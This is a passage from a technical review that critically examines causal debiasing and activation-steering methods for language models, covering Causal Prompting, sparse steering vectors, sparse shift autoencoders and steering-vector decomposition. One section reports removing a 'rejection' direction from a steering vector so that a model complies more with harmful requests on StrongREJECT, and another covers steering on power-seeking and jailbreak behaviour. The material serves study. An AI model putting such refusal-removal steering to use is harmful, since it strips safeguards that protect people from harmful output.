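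The prompts for both voting and Causal Prompting contain worked examples, but only Causal Prompting includes corrections of similar mistakes. The table gives results for Llama 3 on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 82.4% | 56.6% | 52.7% | 41.4% |
| Causal Prompting | 88.0% | 62.8% | 58.5% | 48.1% |
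| Eight random reasoning texts instead of clusters | 84.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 47.1% |
| Clusters, but all answers count equally | 81.4% | 45.1% | 55.1% | 41.3% |

Without clustering, the method is essentially voting plus revision, and it achieves most of the full method's gain on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, about a third on GSM8K and almost none on MATH. When clusters are weighted equally, the method does worse than plain voting on three of the four datasets. Equal weights discard information about how common each line of reasoning was, which plain voting uses.

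Zhang and colleagues apply the method only to questions on which the initial samples disagree enough, and report results for the best threshold for each model and dataset. In 12 of 21 cases, the best threshold left some questions unadjusted, and adjusting every question clearly lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the language-understanding tasks. These results are also hard to reconcile with a causal correction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the examples, which pair wrong and correct reasoning with opposite labels and can lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also favors Causal Prompting in the comparison with voting.

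The most direct evidence on bias comes from modified test questions. In one task, the model judges a review's sentiment toward one aspect of a laptop. The modified reviews reverse the sentiment toward that aspect or others, or add aspects with the opposite sentiment, so a model that relies on the overall tone fails. The other two tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped from the original to the modified questions, with plain voting and with Causal Prompting.

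| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment toward one aspect | 32.6 → 8.3 | 7.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 3.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 6.9 → 8.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 20.8 → 18.3 |
| Checking claims | 8.4 → 11.9 | 14.3 → 13.1 | 12.4 → 12.1 |

The gap shrinks a lot on the sentiment task for every model, so the method seems to reduce reliance on overall tone there. On the other two tasks, the gap changes little or grows, and the improvement is mostly a general rise in accuracy.

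### Changing the background facts

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses questions that come with supporting text. The text $E$ can influence both the query $Q$ and the reasoning $C$, which violates the second front-door condition. The paper's conditional version of front-door adjustment allows this, because holding the text fixed blocks the additional backdoor paths.

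They then simplify the formula by treating the query as a constant, which removes the average over queries. The rest reduces to

$$\sum_e P(e) \sum_c P(A \mid Q, c, e)\, P(c \mid Q, e) = \sum_e P(e)\, P(A \mid Q, e)$$

These are the model's ordinary answer probabilities, averaged over supporting texts. The formula still adjusts for the observable text but no longer for the hidden bias. In the smoking example, the same simplification would leave only smokers in the inner sum and return the raw 85%.

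The implemented procedure is different again. The model names the five entities in the supporting text that matter most to the question and invents a substitute for each. The method then builds five altered texts, each containing four of the substitutes. For every altered text, the model writes new reasoning, and the method computes the share of it that resembles the original reasoning and the share of that similar reasoning that ends in a different answer. If 60% is similar and 80% of that changes the answer, the product is 0.48. The method averages the products over the altered texts, giving more weight to texts that replace more relevant entities, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

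The second share takes the place of $P(A \mid Q, c, e)$ in the formula, but it measures how sensitive an answer is to the facts, not how probable it is. This may still be a sensible test, because an answer that stays the same whatever the text contains probably comes from the model's memory. But a correct answer that happens not to depend on the replaced entities also scores 0.

The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on four datasets (SciQ, HotpotQA, WikiHop and MuSiQue). DeCoT is an earlier causal method that also alters the supporting text.

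| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 20.6% | 36.3% | 45.3% |
| Causal Prompting | 21.3% | 37.9% | 46.3% |
| DeCoT | 21.4% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| Conditional version | 23.3% | 40.6% | 48.4% |

The conditional version beats voting by 2.7 to 4.3 points. Much of this gain depends on which entities it replaces. With reversed weights, which favor the least relevant entities, its average on Llama 3 fell to 37.2%, less than a point above voting. With irrelevant sentences added to SciQ's supporting texts, voting lost 4.1 points on Llama 3 and the conditional version only 0.8. DeCoT lost 0.6, so this robustness may come more from the altered texts than from the conditional formula.

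These experiments also cast doubt on the size of the original gains, since Causal Prompting beat voting by only 0.7 to 1.6 points on average. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zhang and colleagues reported an increase from 41.6% with voting to 58.2% with Causal Prompting, but Zhao and colleagues measured 51.0% and 51.1%. The earlier voting score may have been unusually low, since the same model got only 2.1% when it answered HotpotQA questions without reasoning.

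### Shorter reasoning

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces full reasoning texts with sketches, which are short chains of keywords or equations. A small classifier assigns each question to a type of reasoning. This type and the presence of supporting text determine whether the method uses the standard or the conditional front-door formula. The method samples nine sketches, groups them into four clusters and asks for three revised answers per cluster, for 12 votes in total.

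With either formula, the vote picks the same answer from the same samples, because the supporting text stays fixed and its probability multiplies every answer's score by the same number. As in the conditional version, the query is treated as a constant, which removes the correction for hidden bias.

Li and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets covering mathematics, common sense, multi-step questions and claim checking. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored highest on all seven. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reached 61.3% exact matches on HotpotQA, compared with 57.1% for Causal Prompting and 54.7% for voting, but it scored below Causal Prompting on both mathematics datasets and one common-sense dataset. The sketches typically had fewer than three steps, compared with more than six for full reasoning on datasets such as HotpotQA. Replacing the sketches with full reasoning improved results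 on three datasets, so the main benefit of the sketches is that they require less computation.

Several of the baselines look unreliable. On GSM8K, voting with Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.8%, below the 38.1% for a single reasoning text, although voting normally improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured 82.4% for voting with the slightly older Llama 3 8B. The new method scored 79.7%, which is far above the 30.8% voting baseline but below Zhang and colleagues' result.

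The new method's reported scores on MuSiQue with GPT-3.5 Turbo are 77.0% for exact match and 67.2% for F1. These can't both be right if they cover the same questions. F1 gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for shared words, so it can't be lower than the exact-match score.

### A sparse steering vector

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, apply the front-door idea to hidden states. They argue that only a few of a hidden state's numbers transmit a given behavior, and that editing only those reduces confounding and side effects. Their method, CAS-BiPO, extends BiPO, which trains a steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same question instead of computing a difference of means. The edit is

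$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

Here $v$ is a direction of length 1, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. If $v$ is (0.6, −0.8) and $m$ is (1, 0), the edit changes only the first dimension. After training, a threshold turns each mask value into 0 or 1.

Training adjusts $v$ and $m$ together with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = -\log \sigma\big(s\beta(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sparse} = s\,\lambda_t \sum_i |m_i|, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\, e^{\gamma(\tau - \rho_t)}$$

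$\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the edit's changes to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The sign $s$ is randomly set to +1 or −1. When it is −1, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the rejected response, so training makes the vector work in both directions. The sparsity loss should push mask values toward 0. Its strength $\lambda_t$ grows when the current share of near-zero values, $\rho_t$, is below the target $\tau$.

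But the sparsity loss also contains $s$. When $s$ is −1, the loss falls as mask values grow, and since both signs are equally likely, its effects on mask size roughly cancel. The measured sparsity fits this explanation. For power-seeking, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros produced 66%, 68% and 68%, and a fixed penalty produced 67%. For hallucination and jailbreaks, the masks had only 55 to 57% zeros. The reported range of 10 to 30% of dimensions therefore describes the targets, while the measured sparsity implies that the vectors used about 29 to 45%.

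The table compares CAS-BiPO with the dense BiPO vector at strength $\alpha = 2$. A language model rated the first three behaviors from 1 to 4. The power-seeking and hallucination results are for Llama 2 7B, and the other two are for Mistral 7B.

| Behavior | Dense vector | Sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86 to 2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73 to 3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
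| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7 to 2.3% |

Doan and colleagues report that the sparse vectors retain 97 to 100% of the dense method's effectiveness. These percentages are ratios of raw scores, so they include the score the model would have had without steering. For power-seeking, the dense vector scored 1.79 at strength −1 and 2.16 at strength 1, which suggests a score of about 2 without steering. On that estimate, the dense vector raised the score by about 0.94 and the sparse ones by about 0.87, or 92% as much. A vector with no effect would retain 68% by the published measure.

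The sparse vectors did better in the opposite direction, suppression. At $\alpha = -2$, they lowered the wealth-seeking score to between 1.12 and 1.14, compared with 1.40 for the dense vector. At $\alpha = 1$, jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time with the sparse vector and 82% with the dense one. Doan and colleagues attribute the better suppression to fewer spurious changes. This explanation is untested because they did not measure side effects on other abilities, which Yang and colleagues did for 23 steering methods.

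### A graph without a confounder

The causal graph for CAS-BiPO has three variables, the input $X$, the hidden state $H$ and the output $Y$:

$$X \rightarrow H \rightarrow Y$$

It contains no confounder, so there is nothing for front-door adjustment to correct. The formula Doan and colleagues derive is

$$P(Y \mid do(H = h + \delta)) = \sum_{h'} P(Y \mid H = h + \delta,\, X = x)\; P(H = h' \mid X = x)$$

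where $\delta$ is the steering vector. The first factor doesn't contain $h'$, so it can move outside the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The result is $P(Y \mid H = h + \delta, X = x)$, an ordinary conditional probability. In other words, to find out what a model does with an edited state, one runs the remaining layers on that state. This is true of every steering vector, including a biased one.

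In the smoking example, averaging changed the result because the cancer rate depended on the variable in the inner sum. Doan and colleagues state in their proof that the later layers depend only on the current hidden state, not on its value before the edit, so there is no such dependence.

They also divide the effect of steering into an indirect part that passes through the intermediate variable and a direct part that they equate with side effects. But their graph has no direct path from $X$ to $Y$. Side effects pass through the hidden state too, so this division can't separate them from the intended effect.

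### Concentration inside the mask

To check that the mask finds the dimensions that matter, Doan and colleagues steered Llama 2 at layer 15 and measured how much each dimension changed at layer 16. The mask covered 26.7% of the dimensions and, by their measure, captured 94.3% of the change. A random set of the same size captured 51.2%.

A random quarter of the dimensions should contain about a quarter of the total change, not the reported half. The reported figure makes sense if it is a ratio of vector lengths, because the square root of 0.267 is 0.517. The mask would then contain 0.943² = 89% of the squared change. The average changes per dimension imply a lower share, 58% of the total absolute change. By either measure, the change is concentrated in the mask.

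The residual stream alone would produce much of this concentration, because whatever the edit adds to a dimension at layer 15 is still there at layer 16. Dimensions outside the mask can change only through one layer's response to the edit. If an edit added 1 to each dimension in a random mask covering a quarter of the dimensions, and the next layer then randomly raised or lowered every dimension by 0.2, the mask would contain about 90% of the squared change. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that 49 of the 50 most-changed dimensions lie inside the learned mask.

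Their comparison used the random set only to measure the same edit in a different place. A better control would steer with a vector trained on a random mask and measure both the concentration and the behavior. Another control would train a new vector only on the dimensions outside the learned mask. If that vector steered equally well, the learned mask would be one of many that work rather than the place where the behavior is represented.

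A mask that passed these tests could still preserve an unwanted association. If the preferred responses in the training pairs were also longer or more cheerful than the rejected ones, dimensions that affect length or cheerfulness would help lower the preference loss, so training would tend to keep them.

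## Splitting a steering vector into separate concepts

A mask can only keep or drop whole dimensions of a hidden state, so it can't separate two concepts that use the same dimensions. A more flexible approach is to write the steering vector as a sum of directions, ideally one per concept, and leave out the unwanted ones. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

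$$x \approx \hat x = \sum_k f_k\, w_k$$

Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of the numbers at zero. The directions $w_k$ make up the dictionary.

Most sparse autoencoders are trained on hidden states, which reflect everything in the text so far. Two recent methods train them on differences between hidden states instead. The subtraction largely removes what two texts have in common, so the autoencoder's dictionary only has to represent how they differ.

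### How sparsity separates concepts that change together

Suppose one unit of happiness moves a hidden state by (2, 1), and a change of topic from taxes to weddings moves it by (0, 1). A researcher has three kinds of text pairs. In the first, only happiness rises, by one unit. In the second, only the topic changes. In the third, happiness rises by one unit and the topic moves halfway from taxes to weddings. Averaging the changes from one pair of the first kind and one of the third gives (2, 1.25), so a difference of means would include a quarter of the topic change along with the happiness.

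The table shows how many nonzero numbers three possible dictionaries need to rebuild each difference.

| What changed | Difference | Dictionary (2, 1), (0, 1) | Dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) | Dictionary (2, 2), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness and half the topic | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All three dictionaries rebuild every difference exactly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. The correct one needs the fewest numbers. The researcher doesn't have to know which concepts changed in which pair, or even what the concepts are.

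### Conditions for recovering the directions

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method with a proof. They illustrate it with two product descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each has five attributes, and the two differ in three of them (judgment, color and texture).

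They describe each text by a list of concept values $c$ and assume that the hidden state is a linear function of it, $z = Ac$. Column $k$ of the matrix $A$ is then the direction of concept $k$. For a pair of texts, let $\delta^c$ be the changes in the concepts that vary in the dataset and $A_V$ the columns for those concepts. The difference between the hidden states is

$$\delta^z = A_V\, \delta^c$$

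The sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$, both of them linear apart from added constants. It solves

$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z) \rVert_0 \le \beta$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts nonzero numbers. Joshi and colleagues proved that the decoder's directions are the true concept directions, in an unknown order and each multiplied by an unknown number, under these main conditions:

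- Hidden states depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more such concepts than dimensions.
- For any two varying concepts $j$ and $k$, some pairs differ in $j$ but not in $k$.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, and changes that occur together have no fixed ratio.
- The limit $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes per pair.

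A method with such a guarantee is called identifiable. The proof relies on counting nonzero numbers. If a dictionary of the right size rebuilds every difference exactly, it spans the same space as the true directions, so each learned number is a weighted sum of true changes. That sum is almost always nonzero when any change in it is nonzero, because changes that vary continuously in size almost never cancel exactly.

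When two dictionaries span the same space, each concept $k$ can be matched with a different learned number that depends on it. That number is nonzero whenever $k$ changes, so the learned code can't have fewer nonzero numbers than the true one. For the learned code to have no more nonzero numbers than the true one, the number matched with $k$ must be zero whenever $k$ stays the same. But every other concept sometimes changes while $k$ stays the same, so the number can't depend on any of them.

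The wedding example shows what happens when a condition fails. If happiness never changes without the topic, the first row of the table disappears and all three dictionaries need three numbers. The topic direction is still determined, but the happiness direction can contain any amount of the topic direction. If happiness and topic change by equal amounts whenever both change, the third difference becomes (2, 2), and the dictionary with (2, 2) needs four numbers in total, as many as the correct one.

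Two concepts can still be separated when they are correlated in the data, so the data need not be balanced. For example, happiness and weddings may change together in 90% of the pairs, as long as the rest include enough pairs in which only one of them changes.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet with real text. A concept with two values, such as English or French, changes by a fixed amount if the linear model is exact, so two such concepts that change together violate the continuity condition. Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs from any two prompts in a dataset. But two random prompts may differ in many ways, and the number of concepts that vary across a whole dataset could easily exceed the few thousand dimensions of a hidden state. The correct $\beta$ for ordinary text is also unknown. The researchers set it by training several times from different random starts and choosing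 a value where the runs agreed. They also replaced the count of nonzero numbers, which is hard to optimize, with the sum of absolute values.

### Tests of sparse shift autoencoders

The main test matched each known concept to one learned number and measured how well that number correlated with the concept's labels, where 1 is a perfect score. The table gives results for final-layer states of Gemma-2-2B. The first four datasets consist of single words. Only the linear probe trains on the labels.

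| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, up to two changes per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
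| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The large advantage on correlated concepts is the result most relevant to bias. In that dataset, though, no pair differs in more than one concept, so subtracting the states already separates the two concepts. The dataset in which both concepts can change at once tests the theory more directly, and the advantage there is 0.05. On real text, the method is only slightly better than ordinary sparse autoencoders at detecting refusal, and the probe beats it on all four datasets. The score on the biographies varied widely between runs (0.82 ± 0.21), although an identifiable method should find the same directions each time.

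Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy as the cosine similarity between a learned direction and the actual difference between two held-out texts that differ in one concept. Methods with higher correlation scores generally steered more accurately. But when the autoencoder had more directions than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose while the correlation score dropped substantially, so good steering doesn't require a clean match between directions and concepts. Their language-model experiments used as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, a case the proof doesn't cover.

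The learned directions also transferred to new words. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations worked on words for household objects. On those words, ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

The researchers ran only one test on generated text. They took the direction that correlated best with gender labels in the biographies and added it while Gemma continued openings about professions, such as the chief executive of a startup. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower strength than with a direction from GemmaScope, a published set of sparse autoencoders. The researchers added the direction after the last layer, where it can only raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens, so pronouns were the easiest thing to change. They did not measure whether the rest of the text stayed the same, which would be the main benefit of isolating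 a single concept.

### Steering Vector Dissection

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, start from an existing steering vector and ask which concepts it contains. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, doesn't need matched texts. It takes a positive and a negative dataset, such as answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions, and works as follows:

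1. Record the hidden state at every token of the responses in both datasets.
2. Pair each positive state with the most similar negative state in the same batch, measured by cosine similarity, and subtract. Several positive states may share a partner.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16 directions on these differences, using about four directions per difference.
4. Steer the model with each direction on ten general instructions. Have a judge model, GPT-5.4, compare the responses with unsteered ones and describe what changed.
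5. Keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant to the positive dataset, match their effects on 128 new instructions and don't duplicate one another. Several judge models vote on the final set.

Pairing similar states is meant to cancel the token itself and leave the difference in context. For example, the method might pair a comma in a medical answer with a comma in a cooking recipe. But nobody chooses what the paired states must have in common. The method pairs them using the model's own measure of similarity, so they may share sentence structure but not topic.

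The decoder has no added constant (bias), and the data are not centered. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds each difference as

$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k\, w_k, \qquad f_k \ge 0$$

A constant in the decoder could absorb whatever all the differences share, which is roughly the steering vector itself. The 16 directions would then describe only how individual differences deviate from it. Since the numbers $f_k$ can't be negative, each direction also has a definite sign, so a direction for "refuses the request" can only add refusal to the vector.

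Hiramatsu and colleagues fed the difference-of-means vectors into the trained autoencoders. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, with between 9 and 14 of the 16 directions active. This shows the dictionary can express the steering vector, but not that the model uses those directions as separate concepts. If a dictionary can rebuild a set of differences with nonnegative coefficients, it can also rebuild their average.

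### What the directions contained

They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at half and three quarters of their depth. At Qwen's later layer, the medical vector split into cell signaling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

A judge model named the main concept that steering introduced in each of 128 responses, and the consistency score is the average similarity between these names. The medical difference-of-means vector scored 0.205 at that layer, while the four directions averaged 0.329. On average, the directions scored higher than the difference-of-means vector in seven of the eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the eighth, the difference-of-means vector for unsafe text was already narrow, and most of its effect concerned cyberattacks.

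The filtering explains part of this advantage, because it keeps only directions with consistent effects. To estimate how much, the researchers replaced the autoencoder's directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter. Of 128 candidates in total, 13 random differences and 36 autoencoder directions passed. The random differences that passed beat the difference of means in five of the seven combinations where there were any. The autoencoder mainly supplied more usable candidates, and these scored higher than the random ones in six of the seven.

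Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding perpendicular directions without requiring sparsity, gave higher consistency scores than the autoencoder in five of the eight combinations. But it found different concepts. For unsafe text at the later layer of Llama, its only surviving direction introduced the word "online", while the autoencoder found directions for disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives. Since two different decompositions both have consistent effects, consistency is not evidence that a method has found the components the model itself uses.

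The number of concepts also depends on the size of the dictionary. On the same data, 7 of 16 directions survived, 8 of 32, 18 of 64 and 33 of 128. A new random start gave broadly similar but not identical concepts, and in one case eight directions survived instead of five. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not unique.

### Removing rejection from an "unsafe" vector

In the most informative experiment, the researchers edited a steering vector and measured the model's behavior. They built the vector from the most harmful and the harmless question–answer pairs in a safety dataset, so it should have made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but it mostly didn't. In every combination of model and layer, the dictionary contained at least one direction that made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. One plausible reason is that the model's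 states on harmful text also contain its learned tendency to reject such requests. This would be the kind of association Chu and colleagues describe, in which the subject matter counteracts the intended steering.

To remove the association, they deleted the steering vector's component along a rejection direction, using the same projection that Zou and colleagues apply to hidden states. They then rescaled the result to the original steering strength and tested it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark where higher scores mean fuller compliance with harmful requests.

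| Model and depth | No steering | Difference of means | Rejection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, half | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three quarters | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, half | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three quarters | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

At half depth in Qwen, the edited vector raised compliance sixfold compared with the unedited one. A second random start gave nearly the same result, raising the score from 0.096 to 0.373. Removing the rejection direction found by singular value decomposition raised the score only to 0.107, so the choice of direction mattered, at least in this setting. Elsewhere the gains were small, and at the later layer of Llama the edited vector scored no better than no steering.

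Some of the low scores may come from steering too strongly. The researchers scaled every vector to between 80% and 100% of the average length of a hidden state, and the judge described some of the steered responses in the medical experiment as repetitive gibberish. A garbled answer doesn't help with a harmful request, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused. The researchers also didn't test removing another direction from the same dictionary, such as the one for hacking. If that raised compliance as much, removing rejection in particular would not explain the increase.

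The projection can also delete more than rejection, because the dictionary's directions needn't be perpendicular. Suppose rejection is (1, 0), hacking is (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). The projection leaves (0, 0.8), which lacks the part of hacking that overlaps with rejection. Setting the autoencoder's number for rejection to zero would leave (0.6, 0.8), the whole hacking direction, provided the dictionary is correct.

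### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can infer a unique steering vector from a model's behavior. Let $o(h)$ be the scores the model assigns to all possible next tokens when the hidden state is $h$, and let the matrix $J$ contain the rate at which each score responds to each number in $h$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

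$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $n$ with $Jn = 0$, which are changes that don't affect any score. For every such $n$,

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

So $v$ and $v + n$ have the same effect, and if the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer identically. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three numbers, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have the same effect even though they point 66 degrees apart. Observing more outputs doesn't help, because none of them contains information about the third number.

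The algebra is correct, but it is less clear how much of a real hidden state is invisible in this way. A model has far more possible tokens than hidden dimensions, so $J$ may have no exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on an approximate one, consisting of directions with very small effects. Since $J$ also changes with the prompt, a direction has to be invisible on every prompt, and on all later tokens that depend on the edited state. The approximation also gets worse as the steering strength grows, and vectors nearly as long as the hidden state are large edits.

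The estimated number of visible dimensions is 57 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. These estimates come from the covariance of the hidden states, which shows the directions in which the states normally vary, rather than from $J$, which shows the directions the later layers respond to. Adding a vector along a direction in which the states hardly ever vary could still have a large effect.

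### Did the perturbation tests change anything?

To test the prediction, they added a random vector perpendicular to $v$ and compared the resulting text with text steered by $v$ alone, for traits such as formality and politeness. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, although d reached about 0.7 in some tests on prompts like those used to build the vectors.

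These averages mean little without the size of the perturbation. The random vector had length 1, while $v$ kept whatever length it had. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and nearly identical results would be unsurprising with or without a null space. An earlier version of the paper instead chose the perturbation so that the total length stayed about the same. For perpendicular vectors,

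$$\lVert v + a\,v_\perp \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + a^2 \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2$$

so without rescaling, a total length within 1% of the original allows a turn of only about 8 degrees.

A further test used a perpendicular perturbation of the same length as $v$. In Qwen, it changed the next-token scores about as much as steering did, so a perpendicular vector of that size clearly affects the output, contrary to the null-space explanation. The trait scores may not reflect this change.

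It is also doubtful that steering changed the trait scores at all. These scores combined counts of typical words with features such as sentence length. In the earlier version, random perpendicular vectors used without $v$ scored between 95% and 102% as high as $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath took this as evidence that the vectors are equivalent. But there is no reason to expect a random direction to make text more polite, and in other experiments random vectors had little effect on the target behavior. A simpler explanation is that the scores were already high and neither vector changed them. The reported percentages imply formality scores of roughly 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, and the paper mentions ceiling effects.

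The most striking example is a pair of vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 whose effects differed by only 0.19. They point 123 degrees apart, so each partly opposes the other. If the two have equal length and really are equivalent, their visible parts must be identical and their invisible parts must account for the opposition. With $s$ for the visible share of the squared length, the lowest possible cosine is $s - (1 - s)$, so

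$$2s - 1 \le -0.54, \qquad s \le 0.23$$

At least 77% of each vector's squared length would then have no effect on the output. But if neither vector moved the scores much, their effects would also look alike, and we could infer nothing about a null space from the angle between them. To distinguish these explanations, we need a score that clearly rises with $v$, falls with $-v$, and does not change with a random vector of the same length.

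### What outputs and hidden states can determine

The null-space argument holds even if these experiments are inconclusive. It doesn't contradict the proof for sparse shift autoencoders, because the two use different information. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs, whereas Joshi and colleagues reconstruct the differences between hidden states, so a component that never affects the output still affects the reconstruction.

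| Information used | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any component that the later layers ignore |
| Hidden-state differences | How to divide the space they span into concepts |
| Differences in which few concepts change, in varied combinations | The order, length and sign of the directions |

A difference of means computed from hidden states is reproducible, because a given dataset yields exactly one vector, but that vector may not be the direction of a single concept. The middle row of the table corresponds to another result of Joshi and colleagues. Without the sparsity limit, an autoencoder can reconstruct every difference perfectly even when each of its directions mixes all the varying concepts. Only the assumption that few concepts change at once, and in varied combinations, rules out these mixtures. Steering Vector Dissection also uses sparsity, but nobody has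 shown that its nearest-neighbor pairs satisfy the conditions of the proof.

For steering alone, a component that has no effect on the output is harmless as long as it also has no effect on new prompts. It matters more when researchers inspect a vector for bias, because even a large component along a topic direction may have no effect on the output. Deleting such a component would make the vector look less biased without changing the model's behavior. A low cosine with the topic, such as the one subspace filtering achieved, is therefore best read together with a measurement of what the steered model writes.

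Even a perfectly recovered direction can contain pre-training bias. If the model represents happiness partly along its weddings direction, the happiness column of $A$ has a weddings component, and the autoencoder will correctly recover the column with that component included. Neither varied pairs nor a balanced set of texts can remove it.

The linear model also excludes the interaction that can bias matched pairs. In $z = Ac$, a unit of happiness moves the hidden state by the same vector whatever the subject. If happiness moves it differently for weddings and taxes, no single column of $A$ can describe the effect, and a sparse autoencoder might learn one happiness direction for weddings and another for taxes.

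## Steering against social bias and its effects on other behaviour

Apart from the LLMGuardrail tests on BOLD and ToxiGen, social bias has so far appeared mainly as a side effect of steering toward something else. Steering can also target bias directly, by strengthening fairness to overcome stereotypes the model learned in pre-training. Researchers have tried this with prompts and steering vectors.

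### Bias before and after prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether a model's stereotypes persist when a prompt gives it a task. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun could refer to either person in half of the sentences and to only one in the other half. For each occupation, they compared how often the model picked it for male and female pronouns. If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for carpenters is 50 points. The model's overall bias is the average absolute difference over 40 occupations.

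Bias can be measured from the probabilities a model gives each occupation as a continuation of the text, or from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Asking the model to reason before answering did not weaken the correlation. On questions from the BBQ bias benchmark, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Earlier studies had found little connection, but most examined fine-tuned models of an older type and used different measures of bias before and after fine-tuning.

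A high correlation means that the pattern of bias across occupations stays similar, though the amount can change. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. This is roughly what happened with Llama 3 70B, whose overall bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with an ordinary task prompt while the correlation was 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that their correlations don't show that the original bias causes the later one.

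### Which prompts reduced the bias

The researchers then added remedies to the prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B without worked examples.

| Remedy | Overall bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Model revises its own answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
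| Assigned role and self-reflection | 28.6% | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Prompt states that most people in each occupation defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| The same, with "all" instead of "most" | 18.1% | −0.62 |

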